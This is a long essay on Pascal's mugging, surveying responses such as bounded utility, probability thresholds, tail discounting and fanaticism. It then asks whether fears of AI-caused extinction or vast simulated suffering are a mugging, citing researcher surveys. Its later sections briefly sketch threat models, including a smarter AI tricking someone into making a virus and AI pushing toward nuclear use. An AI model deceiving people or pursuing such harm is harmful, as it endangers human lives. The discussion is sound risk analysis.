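Blaise Pascal argued that we should bet on God's existence because the reward, eternal happiness, is infinite. A common reply is that another god might reward only atheists, and it is easy to argue that the two infinite rewards cancel out. Yudkowsky accepts this reply to the wager but points out that large finite numbers don't cancel unless they are exactly equal. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal also tries to attribute the problem to the paradoxes of infinity, but the mugger assures him that his own powers are "strictly finite".

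Buying insurance, like paying the mugger, means paying now because of something that probably won't happen. If a $500,000 house has a one in 2,000 chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is $250, and a cautious owner might reasonably pay $300 for cover. But insurers have records of house fires, and the loss can't exceed the price of the house. There are no such records of whether strangers who claim magical powers keep their promises, and the mugger can name any stake. According to EA Forum's *Pascal’s mugging*, people sometimes misuse the term for any case with high stakes, whatever the probability.

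### Why doubting the mugger isn't enough

Almost everyone agrees that the mugger is lying, but to apply expected value theory we must also say how sure we are. In the example with 10^30 lives, keeping the five dollars is better only if the chance that he is honest is below about one in 10^33. Even someone that confident would have to pay if the mugger promised a few orders of magnitude more lives.

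One reader of Yudkowsky's post said that if he took such threats seriously, anyone could control him by making unfounded claims with big enough numbers. That is a good reason not to want to follow the theory, but it doesn't show where the calculation goes wrong.

The problem also does not depend on meeting a mugger. The mugger in Hiller and Hasan's *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023) tells readers to imagine that the next person they talk to is secretly making the same offer. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub wants a free pint and claims no magic. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

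The difficulty also affects expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice. This theory replaces an outcome's value with its utility, a score that is higher for better outcomes but need not rise in proportion to their value. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) lists infinite or unbounded value as one of four major challenges to the theory.

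### Sums that don't settle

A simpler puzzle, the St Petersburg gamble, shows how a bet can have no finite expected value. It pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total grows without limit.

The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that something similar happens to a very general kind of reasoner. His agent feeds a number into an unknown environment and gets a number back. It considers every computable rule that fits what it has already seen and gives each one a positive probability. A computer can calculate a lower bound on that probability, as it can when rules are weighted by program length. The agent's utility depends on the number it gets back and has no upper limit.

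The proof compares how fast two quantities grow. Go through a list of all programs, and let B(x) be the largest number that any of the first x programs returns. De Blanc shows that B(x) overtakes any function a computer can calculate, and does so infinitely often. If it didn't, someone could write a program that returned a number larger than B allows for that very program, which is a contradiction. But the minimum probabilities can shrink only as fast as a computer can calculate. So infinitely often there is a hypothesis with

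probability × size of utility ≥ 1

A sum with infinitely many terms of at least that size can't converge to a finite total. If utilities can be very negative as well as very positive, the sum may not approach infinity either. De Blanc concludes that when a computer can calculate an agent's utility function, the agent's expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded, meaning that it always stays between some minimum and some maximum.

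This problem is worse than the original mugging because it affects every action. The agent can't even calculate that it should pay, since neither paying nor refusing has a finite expected utility. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and whose utility depends on everything it will ever perceive. De Blanc admitted that this is like caring about your perception of your family instead of your family. An agent could escape the problem by caring about something other than its perceptions, by considering fewer hypotheses, or by having a utility function that no computer can calculate. He thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest solution.

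*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) instead keeps unbounded utilities and gives infinite expectations different sizes. It assigns the St Petersburg gamble an expected value of log2(ω), where ω is an infinite number, and assigns a one-half chance of the gamble half that value. This allows comparisons between gambles that would otherwise all be worth "infinity". This approach doesn't help against a mugger who offers a St Petersburg gamble, because 10^-20 times an infinite number is still larger than any finite number.

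### A limit on value

A bounded utility function deals with the mugger easily. For example, suppose that the utility of a world with n good lives is

n / (n + 10 billion)

A world with 10 billion good lives scores one half, and no world scores more than 1. If the world already has 10 billion good lives, the 10^30 more that the stranger promises can raise the score by at most one half. At a probability of 10^-20, the expected gain is at most 5 × 10^-21. Giving the five dollars to the malaria charity raises the expected score by about 3.4 × 10^-14, nearly seven million times as much.

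The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that utilities should be bounded. According to *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, he pointed out that if they were unbounded, then for any probability above zero there would be a prize so good that we should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it.

But a limit also affects choices that don't involve muggers. Under the formula above, a guaranteed 10^14 good lives scores 0.9999. A 99.9 per cent chance of any larger number, with no lives otherwise, scores less than 0.999. So by this formula, we should refuse a one in 1,000 risk of ending up with no good lives, even for the chance to multiply their number by a trillion.

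Beckstead and Thomas (2023) give an example with a coin toss in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. One option offers 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other offers 10^80 years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is close enough to the limit, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years, and the first option ranks higher.

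Another problem is that the right choice can depend on distant events that we can't affect. Suppose we discover that remote galaxies contain 10^20 good lives. The world's score is now so close to 1 that five dollars' worth of malaria prevention adds only about 1.35 × 10^-33. The stranger's offer adds about 10^-30, or roughly 740 times as much. Under the formula, we should have ignored him before the discovery but should pay him now, although we have learned nothing about him. A lower limit on the total score would not remove this dependence.

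Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat, so a solution that limits how good things can get must also limit how bad they can get. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on badness even harder to believe, because an extra year of suffering doesn't seem less bad when there has already been a great deal of it.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that we should treat very small probabilities as zero. The French naturalist Buffon later set the threshold at one in 10,000, about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because men of that age don't worry about it. In the twentieth century, the mathematician Émile Borel proposed one in a million for an individual's affairs. With either threshold, Bostrom's Pascal would treat the chance that the mugger will deliver as zero and keep his wallet.

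Bradley Monton also defends ignoring very small probabilities in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that people who always maximise expected utility can easily end up with nothing, because they spend everything on bets that almost never pay out. People also don't live long enough to rely on the common defence of expected value that wins make up for losses in the long run. If each mugging had a 10^-20 chance of paying out, a person who accepted one every second would wait an average of three trillion years for the first payment.

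Wilkinson thinks this argument is much weaker in ethics, because the state of the world depends on many people's decisions. If every living person accepted one such offer per second, humanity could expect a success within about 400 years. That doesn't help with Yudkowsky's mugger, who could be far less likely to be honest, unless there are vastly more decision-makers elsewhere (Wilkinson thinks it plausible that there are infinitely many).

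Thresholds also work badly for risks that many people take. Under Buffon's rule, a person should ignore a one in 20,000 daily chance of causing a fatal accident, but if a million people each ignore that risk, they will kill about 50 people a day.

Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how we describe it. One example from the EA Forum is a catastrophe with a one in 100 chance of happening this century. A century has about 52.6 million minutes, so the chance of it happening in any particular minute is about one in 5 billion. If we ignore probabilities below one in a million, we should take the risk seriously when we consider the whole century but ignore it when we consider each minute separately. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) argues that any theory that ignores improbable possibilities will depend in this way on how we divide them up.

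Beckstead and Thomas consider a solution called tail discounting. We order the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore a small share of the probability at each end, except to break ties. Splitting a catastrophe into minutes then makes no difference, because the catastrophic minutes are all at the bad end and have a combined probability of one in 100. The mugger's miracle is alone at the good end with a probability of 10^-20, so we ignore it.

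This is much better than a simple threshold, but the cut-off still matters too much. If we ignore the best 0.001 per cent of the probability, a chance just below that of creating 10^80 good lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one. We should also still give up any guaranteed benefit for a 0.0011 per cent chance of a large enough prize, and some of these bets look almost as foolish as the mugger's. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of the rule leads either to similarly extreme bets or to circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't solve the problem.

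Christian Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, avoids a threshold by using stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Paying the mugger doesn't dominate refusing, because refusing gives a better chance of doing a little good. Tarsney shows that if we are uncertain enough about how much value the rest of the world contains, many sensible gambles come to dominate their alternatives, but bets that depend on a sufficiently tiny chance of an extreme payoff don't. However, while his rule doesn't require us to pay the mugger, it doesn't forbid paying either.

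### Doubting bigger claims more

Another response keeps expected value theory but changes the probability. One proposal described on the EA Forum sets the chance that someone can affect 10^n people at roughly one in 10^n. If a vast number of people depend on one person, hardly any of them can be that person, so a claim to be that person should start out very improbable. If even someone with this power had only a one in a million chance of using it as promised, the expected number of lives saved would be about one millionth, whatever number the mugger names, and the five dollars would do more good at the malaria charity.

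The penalty can make us too hard to convince. To believe that the stranger can affect 10^30 people, we would need something like 100 independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if his claim is true as if it is false. For 3^^^^3 people, we would need more evidence than anyone could observe. We would have to call him a liar even if he opened a hole in the sky and showed us the machine. The penalty also depends only on the number of people affected, so the proposal needs a second penalty to deal with Bostrom's mugger, who promises all the happy days to Pascal himself.

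Hiller and Hasan test such a second penalty by continuing Bostrom's dialogue. Instead of one probability for every promise, their Pascal gives a formula in which the probability falls about as fast as the reward grows. The mugger replies that if he was going to promise x days of bliss, 2^x of his colleagues are silently promising the same. This makes the expected value infinite, even after Pascal divides it by 1,000 quadrillion because he doubts the story.

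Pascal can answer with a formula that makes the probability fall even faster. But his only reason for choosing it is to keep his wallet, and the mugger can tell another story. Pascal might refuse to give any formula, but then he would have to explain why he can estimate other probabilities and not this one.

Yudkowsky considered a penalty on hypotheses that require a lot of computing time or memory. The penalty would make 3^^^^3 simulated people extremely improbable, but it would also favour the idea that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, which would take less computing than real galaxies. He called it "a hack that solves the problem" and doubted that it was true.

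### Many muggers

In a comment cited in an archived Wikipedia article, *Pascal's mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson noted that people had been talking about assigning a low prior probability to situations in which a great many people are harmed. He suggested that we might worry less about how improbable such harm is and more about whether paying the mugger would make it less likely.

Hiller and Hasan's own solution follows this approach. A stranger asks Pascal to imagine that somebody else will give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing the mugger. This is absurd, but Pascal has no reason to think it less likely than the mugger's story. The mugger mentioned only a miracle that might follow from paying and ignored those that might follow from refusing. When we include both, they cancel, so Pascal's ordinary reason for keeping his money is enough for him to refuse.

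This doesn't mean that we can ignore every small probability. Driving a car makes climate damage slightly more likely than not driving, so nothing cancels that risk. The mugger suggests that Pascal should also ignore the danger of being knocked out, since the chance of it happening in any particular quadrillionth of a second is negligible. Pascal steps back, because distance makes an attack less likely at each of those moments. The solution therefore avoids the objection that defeats simple probability thresholds.

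But the two sides have to cancel exactly, or very nearly. Some of Yudkowsky's readers also suggested that they cancel, and another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. If the mugger's promise makes his miracle even slightly more probable than its opposite, the difference multiplied by 3^^^^3 is still enormous. Hiller and Hasan answer that someone who could grant such wishes would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so the mugger's asking for it is evidence that he can't. This is sensible, but it could leave a small difference in the other direction. Pascal would then have an overwhelming reason to refuse, and a new mugger might be able to reverse the difference with a better story.

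They also say that Pascal has no reason to give one set of miracles a higher total expected value than the other. This reasoning is very close to the principle of indifference, which gives different answers depending on how we list the possibilities. Their argument explains why most of us feel safe ignoring the mugger, but it doesn't prove that the two totals are equal.

### The devil's deals

Penalties and cancellation both work by disputing the mugger's odds. Beckstead and Thomas describe a case in which the odds are known. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9 per cent chance of 10 years. You accept, and he offers a 99.8 per cent chance of 100 years. Each new ticket multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that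 it works is less than one in 10^21, and you die that night.

Every trade looked like an improvement, and yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory about the value of such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** for any guaranteed good, however large, an arbitrarily tiny chance of some much greater finite good is better.
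- **Timidity:** in some cases, no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a very slight fall in the chance of winning it.
- **Intransitivity:** the first option can be better than the second, and the second better than the third, without the first being better than the third.

The proof follows the devil's method. If a theory isn't timid, some increase in the prize always makes up for a slight fall in probability. We can then go from certainty to a probability as low as we like in a finite number of steps, each an improvement. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

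Expected value theory is reckless if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. Bounded utility and tail discounting are timid, so they rule out such good trades near the utility bound or the discounting threshold. Under an intransitive theory, every one of the devil's trades can be an improvement even though the first ticket is better than the last. But someone who follows such a theory might then pay a small fee to get the first ticket back and start trading again.

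Recklessness has its own problems. A reckless theory implies that some gambles, like the St Petersburg gamble, are better than all of their possible results. A player should be willing to exchange whatever she won for another try. Recklessness also leads back to Pascal's wager. If a tiny chance of some huge finite reward beats a guaranteed good, the same chance of an infinite reward must beat it too.

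### Accepting the conclusion

Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism, a view very close to recklessness. It holds that any probability of a good enough outcome, however tiny, is better than a modest good that is certain. His main example is a choice of where to donate $2,000. One charity would certainly save a person from malaria. The other studies how to run computers on positronium, an exotic form of matter, and has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. Fanaticism favours the second charity even if the chance is one in 10^100.

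Wilkinson admits that this seems absurd, but he doesn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, many people considered a medical operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than an operation without risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. If we make such mistakes at 1 per cent, he argues, we shouldn't rely on our intuitions about a chance of one in 10^100. This weakens the objection, but it isn't positive evidence for fanaticism. People in those experiments gave too little weight to risks they should take seriously, and paying the mugger might be an error in the opposite direction.

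One of his positive arguments resembles the devil's deals, and he concedes that a critic might reject it without accepting anything very implausible, by saying that at some point no prize makes up for a further fall in probability. His other arguments are meant to show that rejecting fanaticism is harder to defend than it looks, because people who reject it must either rank similar pairs of gambles inconsistently when only the scale of the payoffs changes, or let absurdly small differences in probability decide between gambles.

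Their choices may also depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, for the same reason that bounded utility made the five-dollar decision depend on remote galaxies. If they don't know what happened there, they may be unable to rank two options, even though they know how they would rank them whatever they found out. Wilkinson finds this harder to accept than fanaticism. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) examines this argument and the related one about distant places and times. Wilkinson has since defended the argument about Egypt against Russell's objections.

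Someone who can't decide between these theories might give each of them some weight. Beckstead and Thomas argue that this is dangerous if we handle doubts about ethics by calculating expected utility, as many philosophers recommend. Suppose you give recklessness a one in 1,000 chance of being correct. On that theory, the mugger can make his offer as valuable as he likes, so a thousandth of its value can still outweigh whatever is at stake on the other theories. You would then have to act recklessly while being almost certain that recklessness is wrong. Some ways of handling moral doubt avoid this result, but they too require giving up expected utility as the rule for weighing theories against each other.

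## Whether worry about improbable terrible minds is a Pascal's mugging

Shmi, the LessWrong commenter who in 2012 called torture a tiny speck among possible programs, wrote in MinibearRex's thread that nobody should worry about simulated torture, accidental or deliberate, until someone could compute at least a rough probability with error bars. Shmi thought people worried anyway because the idea of an enormous number of tortured and murdered simulations horrified them so much that they stopped analysing the odds. Shmi compared singling out torture in this way to Pascal's wager.

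An anonymous user replied that nobody can calculate the probability of something without first defining it. Other comments in the thread show why. DanielLC put the chance of tortured simulations "somewhere in the vicinity of 100%", and stcredzero wondered whether every simulation, perhaps including our own world, might count as torture to some degree. These views need not conflict with Shmi's. If any simulated mind that suffers more than it enjoys counts as tortured, such minds may well exist one day. The minds at issue here, which someone or something keeps in agony on a vast scale, are much less likely.

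Shmi also accused the worriers of a failure of imagination, like picturing aliens that look and think like humans. The anonymous user pointed out that people often make the same charge against anyone who assumes a class of possibilities is very small. If we can think of only one way for something to happen, we may underestimate how often it will happen. Before OpenAI's sign error, for example, few people would have thought of a bug that reversed a reward and its penalty together.

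Shmi's demand for an estimate is too strict, because someone who does nothing until they have one is acting as if the probability were close to zero. The comparison with Pascal is harder to dismiss. It could mean that there is no evidence for the terrible mind, that the worry relies on vast stakes to make up for a tiny probability, or that an equally improbable opposite outcome cancels out the terrible one.

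### Whether there is any evidence

In a Pascal's mugging, the only evidence for the threat is the mugger's word. There is slightly more evidence for terrible minds, because builders aim at things people care about and sometimes miss, and because some powerful people have enjoyed cruelty. A bug at OpenAI once trained a model to produce the text that people rated lowest. This is evidence that the early steps towards a terrible mind can happen, but it is little evidence about whether the later ones would follow.

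Critics of AI risk in general say the later steps are missing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable to avoid "the nature of religious arguments". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) and thinks they help AI companies recruit. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the danger, admitted that specific scenarios are very hard to convey.

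A missing scenario is not always a serious fault. We can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting the moves, but only because we know that the grandmaster is better and wants to win. Whether a future AI will want anything harmful is the point in dispute, so the people who predict disaster can't assume it.

Shmi was probably right that horror distorts judgement. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity* that we tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, which is why people think flying is more dangerous than driving. But we learn nothing about the odds from someone's fear. The objection that evidence is missing works against a specific scenario such as 3^^^3 tortured simulations, which MinibearRex said nobody expects to see outside a thought experiment. It is weaker against near misses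 and cruel owners, because we know something about how each could happen.

### Four probabilities

Whether a vast stake is making up for a tiny probability depends on how tiny the probability is. Suppose an AI might kill everyone now alive, about 8.3 billion people, and ignore future people for now. Multiplying 8.3 billion by the probability gives the expected number of deaths. Multiplying that by $3,710, the malaria charity's price for each death prevented, gives the most it would be worth paying to remove the risk completely. The last two columns apply the thresholds that Buffon (one in 10,000) and Borel (one in a million) proposed.

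| Probability | Expected deaths | Worth paying | Buffon | Borel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 million | $31 billion | Act | Act |
| 1 in a million | 8,300 | $31 million | Ignore | Borderline |
| 10^-12 | 0.0083 | $31 | Ignore | Ignore |
| 10^-20 | 8.3 × 10^-11 | Far below a cent | Ignore | Ignore |

Tail discounting that ignores the worst 0.001 per cent of the probability agrees with Buffon in all four cases if nothing else as bad could happen. If other equally bad outcomes bring their total probability to 0.01 per cent, tail discounting ignores only a tenth of that total and counts the rest.

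If the probability of a terrible mind is one in 1,000, the case for spending a great deal of money to prevent it is an ordinary one, like the case for flood defences. If the probability is 10^-20, the risk to people now alive doesn't justify spending even a cent, so the case for spending needs more victims. If the AI might torture 10^30 simulated people, the expected number of victims is 10^10, more than the present population of the Earth. The argument then depends entirely on the size of the stake, as the mugger's does. So one way to test a worry about a terrible mind is to count only the people now alive and see whether there is still a reason to act.

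### What people have estimated

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. The group asked researchers how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording is from the previous round, as given in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a press report by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio. The median was 5 per cent in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

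The new answers date from December 2024, and only about 10 per cent of the people invited replied. The survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its list from. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the question's framing in the earlier round, and a question that mentions extinction may well make people think of it. Portfolio also mentions a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. These findings are compatible, because someone can give a disaster a 10 per cent chance and still spend more time worrying about fake videos.

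The survey's question combines extinction with disempowerment. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, separates extinction from lesser catastrophes. Its questions define a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of the world's population within five years, as Ezra Karger of FRI explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. FRI held a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022, according to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports the median forecasts for AI.

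The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer figures from an expert panel in May and June 2026. They cover catastrophe but not extinction, and they depend on how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| AI causes | Respondents | Median estimate |
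|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% |
| Extinction by 2100 | AI experts, 2022 | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.1% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | AI experts, 2022 | 12% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, slow progress | Experts, 2026 | 2% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, rapid progress | Experts, 2026 | 10% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | AI researchers, 2024 | 10% |

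Medians don't show how much people disagree about the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes the answers 50 Nordic researchers and experts gave to a newspaper's questions. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent, others thought the evidence very weak, and some said that too little is known to estimate it.

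Individual researchers have given high figures too. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance at about 50 per cent, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI, it adds, reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years, assuming nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. In an interview quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10 per cent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

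*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and got much the same answer. The models learned from text in which people discuss that figure, so their agreement is hardly independent confirmation.

### When the probability isn't small

Many people who worry about AI reject the comparison with Pascal's mugging because they don't think the probability of disaster is small. Nate Soares calls the death of everyone on Earth "the most likely outcome". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky say they expect this to happen if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

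This reply works for extinction. Every figure in the table is far above Buffon's threshold, and so is the sceptics' 0.12 per cent. These figures are judgements about something that has never happened, so they could all be much too high. But someone who thinks the true figure is 10^-12 should say what the forecasters got wrong. That would be a dispute about evidence, which a theory of how to treat tiny probabilities can't settle.

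None of these figures is a probability of vast suffering, and the argument about extinction doesn't automatically extend to it. The AI Impacts question might include a future in which an AI keeps people alive in misery, since they would be severely disempowered. A researcher who reads it that way and answers 10 per cent could consistently give such a future any probability up to 10 per cent, even 10^-20. The forum users who discussed OpenAI's sign error guessed at the odds of a similar error ending in catastrophe, and their figures ran from one in 30,000 to below one in a million. Those guesses covered only that kind of error, and suffering on that scale might arise in other ways.

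Other surveys use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks to have more than a 10 per cent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years, but that category included financial losses of $100 billion. Such estimates therefore don't show that terrible minds are likely.

### One person's effect on the risk

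A critic can accept a high probability of disaster and still say that the individual is being mugged, because no one person is likely to make a difference. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent and a grant of $1 million would lower it to 9.9999 per cent. The grant has a one in a million chance of preventing the disaster. In expectation it saves 8,300 lives at about $120 each, roughly a thirtieth of the malaria charity's cost per life, but it will almost certainly achieve nothing. A donor who follows Buffon should therefore keep the money, however high the overall risk.

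A single vote hardly ever decides a national election, yet few people would say that a voter who hopes to influence the result is the victim of a Pascal's mugging. A donor whose grant lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million is in a similar position. If the effects of 10,000 such grants add up, they lower the risk by one percentage point. If all of those donors follow a rule of ignoring one in a million chances, they together accept an extra one in 100 chance of extinction.

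In a real Pascal's mugging, individual contributions don't add up in this way. If everyone on Earth gave the mugger five dollars, the chance that he has magical powers would still be 10^-20. So we can ask whether many people acting together would change the probability by a worthwhile amount. For extinction they might, on most of the estimates above. For a mind that tortures 10^30 people, they could reduce the probability by no more than its initial value. If that is 10^-12, even humanity as a whole, like the single donor, could change the probability only by a tiny amount.

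A voter also knows which candidate the vote will help, while someone funding AI safety may not know whether a grant will lower the risk or raise it. The grant might produce a method that makes AI more profitable and speeds up its development, and a careful laboratory that slows down might let a careless one finish first. Suppose the grant has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by a certain amount and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit is then a fifth of what it would be if the grant were sure to help. If the chances are 50 and 50, it is zero. This uncertainty seems a better objection to many grants than that their effect is small.

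### Whether opposite outcomes cancel

In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, the philosopher Derek Leben applies the idea of cancelling to AI as a whole. He compares worries about AI with a lawsuit by the chemist Otto Rössler, who feared that the Large Hadron Collider might make a black hole and destroy the Earth. Leben suggests ignoring a possible disaster unless it passes a threshold of plausibility, but he doesn't give a number for the threshold. If a disaster that would end humanity passes it, he treats that outcome as an infinite loss that no finite benefit can outweigh.

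He thinks the black hole may fail this test, while AI passes it. But he also finds it plausible that humanity could die out because it never built an advanced AI that could have saved it from some other threat. The two infinite losses cancel, leaving only ordinary benefits, such as an end to poverty and disease, so he concludes that people should build AI.

Leben thinks AI passes the test because so many values are possible that a very powerful AI's values will almost certainly conflict with ours. This is a counting argument, so it needs support from facts about how people build AI. Also, the two losses cancel only because Leben calls both infinite, which makes their probabilities irrelevant once they pass the threshold. Suppose instead that the losses are equal and finite, that building AI now carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and that going without it carries a 1 per cent risk per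 century. Waiting ten years then adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk, so waiting is safer if the extra time lowers the risk from AI below 9.9 per cent.

The natural opposite of a terrible mind is a wonderful one. DanielLC hoped that euphoric simulations would be more common than tortured ones. If the two were equally likely, and the euphoric ones were as good as the tortured ones are bad, they might cancel in a decision about whether to build AI at all. They wouldn't cancel in a decision about whether to check for a flipped sign, because the check makes the terrible outcome less likely and the wonderful one more likely. Keeping a full description of human values out of an early AI, as Arbital recommends, is a harder choice because it makes both outcomes less likely. So we have to compare how much each action changes the two probabilities, and the changes will rarely be exactly equal.

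### Reasoning without a reliable number

One way to proceed is to check whether a decision changes within the range of serious estimates. FRI's sceptical group put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12 per cent, and its concerned group put it at 20 per cent. If we treat existential catastrophe as the death of everyone alive, a precaution that removes a tenth of the risk saves about a million expected lives on the sceptics' estimate and 166 million on the concerned group's. At the malaria charity's price per life saved, the precaution is worth about $3.7 billion to the sceptics and $620 billion to the concerned group. Both groups should therefore pay $1 billion for it, but only the concerned group should pay $100 billion.

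This is safer than averaging the estimates. The ordinary average of 0.12 and 20 per cent is about 10 per cent. The geometric average, which is the square root of their product, is about 1.5 per cent, and the disagreement is no reason to prefer either. A reader in the discussion under Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* says that a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a 17 per cent chance call for very similar policies, since either way we should try to lower it by a few orders of magnitude. That sounds right when the precautions sacrifice little. It is less clear for a long halt to AI development, which would also delay whatever good AI can do.

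The range of probabilities for vast suffering is far wider. Someone might argue that the probability is 10^-12 but allow a 1 per cent chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is one in 1,000. The combined probability is then about one in 100,000, nearly all of it from the possibility of a mistake. Extremely low estimates are therefore hard to defend unless we are extremely sure of the reasoning behind them. The mugger could similarly ask Pascal to allow a 1 per cent chance that he is honest. Pascal should refuse, because nothing supports that figure except the mugger's request. Someone who worries about terrible minds likewise has to explain where the one in 1,000 comes from.

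The formula for a single project covers the steps up to the release of a dangerous mind, but extinction requires a further step. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, people live in many places and don't all depend equally on modern infrastructure, so a process that destroys the world's institutions would need another way to kill the survivors. For suffering on a vast scale, the AI would instead have to be able to create or keep alive a great many minds, and something would have to make it want them to suffer or not care that they do.

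Multiplying the probabilities of such steps can give a figure that is much too low. Ten steps at 50 per cent each come to about one in 1,000 if they are independent, but an AI that can manage the first five may easily manage the rest. Some routes may also skip a step, since extinction could happen without a separate collapse of civilisation first.

Cheap precautions can be justified with much less certainty. Suppose an engineer can write a test for $1,000 that confirms before training that the system scores a known good answer above a known bad one. If we count only people now alive, the test is worth its cost if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 3 in 100 billion. It would also catch ordinary bugs that waste computing time, so a developer has reason to run it even if the terrible outcome is impossible, and doesn't have to settle the theory of tiny probabilities first.

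If a forecaster gives a low probability of disaster because they expect precautions, their forecast isn't a reason to drop those precautions. Another of Hanania's readers suggests that some optimistic forecasts assume governments will restrict or ban dangerous AI. The FRI panel gives some support for this, since some members thought a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity was less likely because smaller disasters would prompt protective rules first.

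Khlaaf's demand for falsifiable claims can also guide the search for evidence. Nobody can safely test whether an AI would kill everyone, but researchers can check whether the steps along the way are possible. A RAND Corporation report cited by CityNews found that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of safeguards in the command systems, but that this might change if countries built AI into decisions about using them. On biological weapons, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a much smarter AI could trick someone into making a virus. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University replied that the whole process fails if one part is out of place. Experiments on how much AI helps people with harmless but equally difficult laboratory work would show which of them is closer to the truth. Rapid AI progress by 2030 would be a more general warning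 sign, since the FRI panel's median estimate for catastrophe rises from 2 to 10 per cent in that case.

Evidence about near misses would come from counting reversed training runs. If developers checked 1,000 independent training runs and found no reversal, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3 in 1,000, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million clean runs. Developers could therefore learn fairly soon that the risk is larger than we hoped, but confirming that it is as small as Shmi supposed would take a very long time.
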